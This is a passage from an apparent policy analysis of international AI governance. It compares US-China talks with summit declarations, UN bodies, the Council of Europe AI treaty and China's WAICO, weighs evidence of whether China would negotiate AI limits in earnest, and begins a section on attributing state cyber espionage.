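Under international law, a treaty between the United States and China would not bind the EU without its consent, but in practice Europe might have little choice. Bessent said in an interview, Reuters reported, that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". If the two governments agreed on one test for whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, European companies would get models built to pass that test, because they mostly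 use American and Chinese models. If the EU demanded a stricter test, developers could release their models in Europe later or not at all.

If Washington let China buy more chips in return for safety measures, European data centres would compete with Chinese buyers for the output of the same factories. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* argues that Europe can't become independent of the two powers while it lacks its own chips, infrastructure and models.

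Giving Europe a seat would reduce this risk, but someone would have to decide who represents it. The Commission enforces the AI Act, the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and each member state runs its own armed forces and intelligence services. A single European negotiator couldn't make promises about all three.

### What governments signed at the summits

Since 2023, governments have also met in larger groups, at one series of summits on AI in general and another on its military uses. The table shows who endorsed the final texts.

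| Meeting | United States | China | EU or its members | Total support | What supporters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | EU | 28 states and the EU | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and states should study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Yes | No | EU | 27 states and the EU | To work on identifying when a model's risks would be severe |
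| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | EU | About 60, without the United Kingdom | To favour open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | EU | More than 80 | To widen access to AI and cooperate voluntarily on trustworthy AI |
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Yes | Yes | Many members | More than 50 states | To use military AI responsibly |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Yes | No | Many members | More than 60 states | To keep humans responsible and follow international law |
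| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | No | No | 22 of 27 members | 45 states | To adopt national policies that keep humans responsible |

None of the seven texts is legally binding, so a government that ignored one would face criticism but no penalty. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made firmer promises than the ministers did. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. China's Zhipu was one of the sixteen, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

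The two governments that refused to sign the declaration in Paris gave very different reasons. Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain but would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign. A year later, in New Delhi, both governments endorsed a text that emphasised access and included only voluntary steps.

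Support for the military texts fell. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that only about a third of the countries present in A Coruña agreed to the declaration on the day. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign. A few more countries joined later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 supporters. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, are not among them.

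Governments left three of an expert commission's five main recommendations out of the final text of the A Coruña conference, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). They dropped a permanent dialogue, an expert network and a binding agreement to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the conferences can survive without the superpowers because two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, started them. The conferences may well survive, but without American or Chinese support they can't restrain the two countries whose military AI matters most.

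Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where two powers achieved more than a larger group. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Yet a year earlier, Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their statement was brief and set up no checks, and neither leader had to accept conditions from states without nuclear weapons.

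### All states through the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies and researchers once a year. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

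Neither body can make rules, inspect laboratories or punish anyone. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. It has dealt with military AI through separate resolutions sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, one of which called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

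The panel could still help negotiators. Washington and Beijing disagree about how urgent loss of control is, and a shared account of the evidence might narrow that gap. But the United States rejected the panel before it began work. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with China and European states in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel includes two American and two Chinese scientists, but the American delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate.

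The argument for the UN is mainly about fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Countries without frontier developers will still suffer if a powerful model goes wrong, and nobody else will represent them. But although the Assembly outvoted the United States on the panel, it has no power over American laboratories.

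### Two treaties with separate memberships

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

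Until then, signatories must only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh argues, as reported in Portfolio, that governments improve their reputations by signing and can put off the burden of changing their laws. Once in force, the treaty would require governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party would choose how to deal with private companies, and the EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act. The treaty exempts national-security activities, excludes defence and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. It would therefore do little about the training of frontier models, even if every signatory ratified it.

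China proposed a different organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). By mid-August, WAICO had 38 founding states.

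China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and a Chinese spokesman said China was the first to ratify it. A Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. The Russian outlet Klerk gives that date for the agreement itself, but it may have confused the agreement with the decree. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

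Anna Sytnik, who advises Russia on the BRICS group of emerging economies, examined WAICO's founding agreement in the Kommersant article *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Each member has one vote in the governing council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and members must settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. So it could help write technical standards, but it isn't designed to verify or enforce a limit on frontier training.

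Sytnik doubts that equal votes in WAICO will mean equal influence. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, no permanent body of independent scientists will advise the members, and the agreement doesn't cap the share of the budget that one donor may provide. No G7 or EU state has joined, nor have four of the eleven BRICS members, including India. But Sytnik also explains why poorer states find WAICO attractive. The UN can offer them principles, while China has offered 5,000 training places and weather-warning systems for 30 countries.

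Before the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. American membership seems very unlikely, since the other members could outvote the United States. The United States also leads a rival coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. American officials have drafted a warning that states joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, Sytnik reports. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so it may be the first to learn whether the United States would act on that warning.

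### Speed against reach

One argument for a small group is that each additional state makes unanimous agreement less likely. If each state independently has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all *n* states accept it is 0.9^*n*. That is 81% for two states, 73% for three, about 2% for WAICO's 38 founders, and practically zero for all 193 UN members. Real governments influence one another, and negotiators can raise the odds by weakening the text. The weak commitments in New Delhi probably helped attract many supporters.

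Nuclear testing shows both sides of the argument. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of failed talks on a wider ban. More than a hundred other states later joined. But France and China had not taken part in the talks and refused to sign. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

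How many states an agreement needs depends on what it covers. Few countries besides the United States and China could now train a frontier model by themselves, so a limit on training could work for some years with only those two. After that, developers might move their work to a country that hadn't joined. An agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading would need many more states to enforce it, because a criminal in any country can download an open-weight model.

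*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with a small group of allies. They would first regulate their own developers, then create an international agency to monitor one another's rules. States without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips, and agreements with rivals would come last. Belfield thinks chips suit this approach better than nuclear materials do, because many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

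The plan might work well for countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which need foreign chips and have no frontier developers. It is weaker against China. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them adds little, and an agency designed by rivals without China would confirm China's suspicion that they want to contain it. Promising chips would be a stronger incentive, but until there are reliable checks, it has the same drawbacks as trading chips for safety measures.

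China therefore has to be among the first parties to any agreement that limits frontier models. If the agreement covered only warnings or shared tests, the United States and China could write it themselves and let other states join later on the same terms. If it limited compute, they would need to bring in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the other chip-producing states before signing, because those governments would have to enforce part of it. The UN could then invite the remaining states to join, though they would have little chance to change the text. Some governments would resent that and stay out, as France and China did with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

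## Judging whether China would take part in earnest

No limit on frontier models can work without China, so other governments have to judge whether Beijing would keep its side of an agreement or merely attend the meetings. They can't see what Chinese leaders intend, so they must rely on what China does. Five tests help, listed roughly in order of how much a state gives up by passing them: whether China signs, whether it sends people with technical knowledge and the authority to make promises, whether it changes its practice at home, whether it accepts some loss, and whether it lets others check its compliance.

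An insincere government can easily pass tests that demand little of it, so observers learn little from them. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a government is sincere. A sincere government would sign a vague declaration 95% of the time, and one playing for time would sign 90% of the time. A signature then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.95/0.90, which raises the observer's estimate from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose a sincere government would hold back a strong model that failed a safety test half the time, and an insincere one 5% of the time. If the government holds the model back, the odds rise tenfold and the estimate goes to 91%. If it releases the model, the estimate falls only to about 34%, because a sincere government would also release it half the time. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, an act that requires a real sacrifice is much stronger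 evidence of sincerity than a signature.

### Signatures and delegations

China endorsed four of the seven summit texts that governments have negotiated since 2023, and the United States endorsed five. None of the texts is binding, so the difference means little. Some promises aren't even written down. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording.

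Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported that a very large Chinese delegation filled the space left by Trump administration officials and the heads of American frontier laboratories at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026. But many of the Chinese officials and executives had come to promote their country's open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. Such delegations win influence over technical standards, as China has already done at the UN with facial recognition and automated driving, but they don't show whether Beijing would send people who could negotiate over a dangerous model.

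### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The best evidence on whether China would take part in earnest comes from the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to bring together government experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

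Washington had already ruled out the subject Beijing cared about most. An American official told reporters beforehand that the United States would not negotiate over its policies for protecting technology, but would raise the security risks of China's use of AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In an interview carried by WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Chinese officials were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" while the Americans took the task seriously.

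China gave a different account. The Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It said both sides presented their views on the risks of AI and their measures for governing it, and that China argued for a leading role for the UN and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. The headline of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

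The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted that Watson didn't say what kind of misuse she meant.

On paper, the American and Chinese delegations were less different than people usually say. Singer's summary, which has become the standard account, is that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent foreign-policy experts. The choice of Yang, a specialist in relations with America, to lead the Chinese side fits that account. But both governments' statements also list China's science ministry, its industry ministry, its main economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services, so the agencies with authority over Chinese developers did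 send people. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. The delegations differed more in what their governments had told them to talk about.

The Geneva meeting is weaker evidence of Chinese bad faith than Center claims. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called it "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) and said that poor diplomatic preparation had left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. Without an agreed agenda, a Chinese government that feared AI disasters might have behaved much like one that didn't care about them. China also had little reason to make commitments to an administration that faced an election six months later. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard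 any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Neither side said whether or when they would meet again, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a newsletter report from the time. Yet six months later Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan described as proof that the two countries could do something on AI.

In the same week as the Geneva meeting, Chinese and American experts with close ties to their governments met in Thailand for a longer and more detailed technical discussion, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track 2. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of their own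 since October 2019. China therefore has people who can discuss loss of control in detail. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, explains that they rarely take part in official talks because, in both countries, most of the expertise is in companies and universities while the authority is in government.

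China and the United States resumed official contact on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If trade officials remain in charge of the AI talks, both sides could again face the problem of who attends.

### What China enforces at home

China has regulated AI earlier and in more detail than the United States has. A foreign negotiator needs to separate the rules officials enforce from documents that only state intentions, and to check whether the enforced rules address the dangers an international agreement would cover.

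| Measure | Since | Binding? | Covers loss of control or weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes | Barely |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Safety commitments by 17 companies | December 2024 | No | In part |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No regulatory power | Yes, through research and foreign contacts |
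| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Yes |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | September 2026 | Guides judges, but isn't a law | Not its main subject |

Registration is the strongest of these. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot or image generator able to influence opinion must first assess the product's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The government also punishes companies that ignore the rules. In June 2025 the regulator said a campaign begun in April had dealt with more than 3,500 offending AI products.

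The assessment mostly concerns what a model says. A technical document that regulators adopted in 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and copyright, but not a model's escape from human control. A developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous system and use it internally without registering it.

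The labelling rules require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both visible marks and hidden ones that software can read. Platforms must look for the marks and warn users. This helps against fraud and deception but does little about frontier risk. But both systems show that Beijing can make hundreds of companies change their products quickly. If it agreed to an international rule on testing, it would already have the offices and enforcement experience to apply it.

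China has mostly addressed the most extreme AI risks through voluntary guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that AI could escape human control or spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends grading risks and keeping the means to stop a system, but no company faces a penalty for ignoring it. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to set up safety teams and to have testers attack their models before release. The industry alliance that collected these promises can't fine companies that break them.

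The China AI Safety and Development Association often acts as China's counterpart to Britain's AISI or America's CAISI. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It can't order a company to hand over a model, but some of its members do serious work. Singer notes that when the Shanghai AI Lab published results from its tests for extreme risks, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said they resembled his company's findings.

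A national AI law could make the guidance binding, but China hasn't passed one. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. In July 2026, two Chinese legal scholars said in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* that China should continue with rules for particular sectors and pass a general law when conditions allow. They wanted lawmakers to focus for now on removing barriers to AI development. Over the next three to five years, China might move its registration and security assessment requirements from administrative rules into higher-level law.

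China has continued to develop AI rules sector by sector. In August, lawmakers began reviewing a draft that would make carmakers handle traffic violations committed while a self-driving function is on, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law*. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 points of guidance for AI disputes, which the Russian newspaper Vedomosti called the country's first comprehensive set of judicial rules on the subject. At their early November session, lawmakers adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, Xinhua reported, but no general law on AI.

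China has therefore changed its practice at home, but mainly to control information and protect consumers. Foreign governments can trust Beijing to enforce a rule it wants, but they have much less evidence that it wants a rule on frontier risk that would slow Chinese developers.

### What China has given up, and what it has let others check

Beijing has imposed heavy costs on its technology companies before. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped Ant Group, a payments company, from selling more than $34 billion in shares. But that served China's own political and financial aims. A negotiator has to look at other treaties to see whether China makes sacrifices to keep an international promise and lets outsiders verify that it has.

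China's record on CFC-11 includes both a serious breach and a recovery. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned almost all production of it worldwide from 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991 and shut most of its CFC production in 2007, ahead of the deadline. The treaty's fund promised $150 million for closing the plants, in yearly instalments that depended on audits.

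In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that world emissions of CFC-11 had risen again, by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how winds carry the gas. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase made up between 40% and 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam makers who openly said they used the banned gas because it was cheaper.

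China's government said its inspections had found too little illegal production to explain the whole increase. It still sent inspectors to foam makers, prosecuted offenders and promised more monitoring stations. In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below the level before the breach.

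The case is encouraging because China corrected the breach within a few years of its exposure, at some cost to its own manufacturers. It also suggests that the central government may fail to notice, or to stop, cheating by companies that local officials protect. Under an AI agreement, there would be far fewer companies to supervise. But a training run releases nothing comparable to CFC-11, which scientists could detect by measuring the air in Korea and Japan, without Beijing's permission. If *p*, the chance that others notice a breach, had been close to zero for CFC-11, the illegal production would probably have continued.

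China's nuclear record is less encouraging. It has refused to join talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, arguing that the United States and Russia have far more weapons. The United States had 3,708 warheads in its stockpile in 2024, according to RSIS (2024), and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI put China's total at about 500. In 2020 Fu Cong, then China's chief arms-control diplomat, said Beijing would gladly join the talks if Washington came down to China's level. The argument has some merit, since equal cuts or a freeze would leave China with the smaller arsenal. Beijing could make the same argument about a limit on frontier training. But by SIPRI's count China added about 90 warheads in 2023 alone, and it did not become more willing to negotiate as the gap narrowed.

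China has also used arms-control talks as a bargaining tool. American and Chinese officials held a rare round in November 2023. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry suspended discussion of another round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, which in Beijing's view had damaged the political conditions for the talks. A quarrel over something else could similarly stop an AI agreement from working.

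Military hotlines have failed for the same reason. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had already cancelled several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them at Woodside. By January 2024 the two countries' top generals had spoken by phone and lower-ranking officers had met in person, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Chinese officials tend to treat good relations as a precondition for contact, while American officials want contact most when relations are bad. An AI incident line would be nearly useless if it worked only in calm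 periods.

China admits inspectors under some treaties. International inspectors regularly visit its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information about its nuclear exports and activities. Neither arrangement limits Chinese military power. But China has refused foreign scrutiny that might have embarrassed it. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of COVID-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Chinese officials called the plan arrogant and unscientific. Beijing could see an inquiry into a serious AI accident in much the same way.

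Chinese experts have set conditions for checks on AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts mutual exchanges on incident reports and methods for testing models, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that sensitivity about nuclear weapons makes mutual transparency hard to achieve soon, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He recommends starting with civilian risks.

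### The United States and the European Union

The United States would not pass all five tests either. It signs many texts but often resists binding ones. In November 2026, UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists accused Russia, the United States and other military powers of blocking stronger language, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

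Washington has capable testers at CAISI, but US rules on AI change with the president. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao says promote evaluations of frontier models. That month his administration also abruptly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, causing what Semafor called massive disruptions for foreign customers. So Washington, like Beijing, will act against its own companies' interests when it sees a threat to national security.

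The United States has a mixed record on accepting arms inspections. It admitted Soviet and later Russian inspectors to its nuclear bases for decades, but in 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. American AI companies could make the same argument against inspections that might expose their model weights.

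The largest doubt about the United States is whether it would stay in an agreement. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and it left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Some of these exits had a stronger case than others. NATO allies agreed that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits when Trump abandoned it, and Iran lost the benefits anyway. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider that China could also keep to an agreement and lose its benefits because the United States left.

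Openly leaving an agreement does less harm than cheating in secret, because the other parties know at once and can end their own restraint. But it can still harm them greatly. If China had slowed its frontier training for two years and an American president then withdrew, China could not recover the lost time. China would therefore want the United States to give up something early, just as the United States would want proof that China was complying.

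The European Union does best on domestic law because of the AI Act. It also signs most international texts and has technical staff at the Commission's AI Office. But it has given up little frontier capability, since it doesn't have much to give up. Some of its members have also shown how quickly a treaty can lose support when governments feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the international ban on anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia.

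### Delay, a route to chips, or fear of losing control

Center, the best-placed sceptic about China, wrote before the September 2026 summit that, if the past was a guide, China would have little interest in anything beyond a competitive advantage. He thinks Beijing may see American worries about AI as an opportunity, because Chinese companies can keep spreading their models around the world without discussing their safety while American companies argue about slowing down.

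China also has a reason to keep talking that is unrelated to safety. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Talks on AI give Beijing another way to keep Trump friendly and to bring up chips.

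Xiao takes the hopeful view. She points out that Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his July 2026 speech in Shanghai to AI safety, and called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential state think tank, warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, was struck to hear from Beijing that technology was moving faster than even the Chinese government could manage. China's ruling party also has an obvious reason to fear machines it can't control, because it puts so much effort into controlling society.

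Even Center says that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that having several capable models has given China more confidence. Xiao concedes that by early September Beijing had published no clear agenda or specific objectives for the renewed talks.

Both Washington and Beijing can have mixed motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official, said the talks would help the United States see where Chinese AI was going and understand its vulnerabilities. She also mentioned exploiting them. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the Americans were coming to collect intelligence. The two readings of China are also compatible, since its leaders may sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want every chip they can get.

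An agreement would depend on which aim China puts first when its aims conflict, and some future events would help to show this. One sign would be whether the talks survive a dispute. Three days after the new American chip rule of November 2026, China promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the Shenzhen meeting, whereas in 2024 it had suspended the nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. That is mildly encouraging, but a government hoping to prevent further controls would also have stayed. It would be more telling if China kept sending technical officials after it was clear that Washington would offer no chips in return.

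A binding Chinese rule on loss of control would be stronger evidence, especially if it covered models that companies use internally as well as public ones. It would be weaker evidence if it covered only text that offends the censors. Reciprocal checks would also help to show whether China was in earnest. If Washington offered to submit to the same tests and China still refused, Cai's objection to rules defined by one side would no longer explain the refusal.

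The clearest sign that China was taking part in earnest would be Beijing stopping a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model that gave dangerous help with hacking or biological weapons. Free models have become one of China's main sources of influence abroad, and in Shanghai Xi called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". If Beijing blocked the release, the company would lose users, and China would lose some of the goodwill it has won in poorer countries. A government that only wanted to delay or to obtain chips would have little reason to accept that loss unless it expected a lot in return.

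## Weighing the accusations of cyber espionage

The United States, China and several European governments accuse one another of hacking. Some accusations come with detailed evidence, while others rest on little more than a government's word. The accusations also affect trust to different degrees, because negotiators can tolerate a rival that reads diplomats' email but will worry much more about one that keeps hidden access to power grids or copies AI models.

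### How investigators decide who did it

Attributing a cyber operation means judging who carried it out and how certain that judgment is. Investigators usually begin with technical traces on the victim's network, such as the malicious code, the flaw that let the intruders in, and the addresses of the computers they worked from. If the same code or address turned up in an earlier intrusion, one group may be behind both. Security companies name such groups long before anyone knows who belongs to them. Microsoft, for example, gives names ending in "Typhoon" to groups it links to China.

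Investigators then look at how the group works. In 2017 PwC and BAE Systems found that a group known as APT10 kept roughly to office hours in China's time zone. Investigators also consider whom the group targets, because a group that spends months reading the email of Tibetan exiles is probably not working for money.

These clues rarely identify a person or an employer. To do that, governments rely on intercepted messages, informants and access to the hackers' own computers. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and taken over a security camera, which showed who came to work. If a government publishes such evidence, the hackers will cut off its source, for example by removing the camera. The public therefore tends to see the malware and the addresses, but not the material that persuaded the government.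 Allies may see more in private. The United States won't show China how it watches Chinese hackers, so China can always reply that it has seen no proof.

Even when investigators know who the hackers are, they may not know who gave the order. Files leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor, showed that the company hacked foreign governments and sold what it found to Chinese police and security agencies. American prosecutors later said that the company sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

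American agencies describe their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. High confidence means the judgment rests on good information from several sources, but it may still be wrong. Claims in a single report can also differ in confidence. In May 2023 Microsoft stated without qualification that the Chinese state sponsored the group it calls Volt Typhoon, but it had only moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

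Investigators have suspected the wrong culprits. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Hackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged evidence pointing to a North Korean group, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

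Forgery is most misleading when several clues have one origin. Suppose each of three clues is four times as likely if China is responsible as if someone else is. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and an investigator who began with even odds should now be about 98% sure. If one forger could have planted all three, they may be no stronger evidence than one clue, and the investigator should be only 80% sure. Most of the main accusations against China concern long campaigns, which are harder to fake than single attacks because the forger has to keep up the disguise for years.

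### Four kinds of operation

| Operation | What the intruder wants | Effect on trust in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on governments | Secrets about policy and defence | Small, because states expect it, though it can expose negotiating positions |
| Commercial cyber theft | Trade secrets for the state's own companies | Larger, because inspectors' findings might reach a competitor |
| Pre-positioning | Hidden access to infrastructure, for use in a conflict | Severe, because it looks like preparation to do harm |
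| Taking AI technology | Weights, designs or a model's abilities | Severe, because it shrinks the lead that one side hopes to keep |

The purpose of an intrusion is usually harder to establish than the intruder's identity. Intruders who can read a company's email may also be able to steal its designs or shut down its network, so outsiders often can't tell which of these they intended.

### Spying on governments

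In early 2021 hackers used four previously unknown flaws to break into Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their own email. They and the groups that followed them compromised tens of thousands of servers around the world. On 19 July the United States and its allies issued coordinated responses that differed in how directly they blamed the Chinese state. The United States said it had high confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible, and Britain blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. The EU said only that the activity had come "from the territory of China" and urged the Chinese authorities to act against it.

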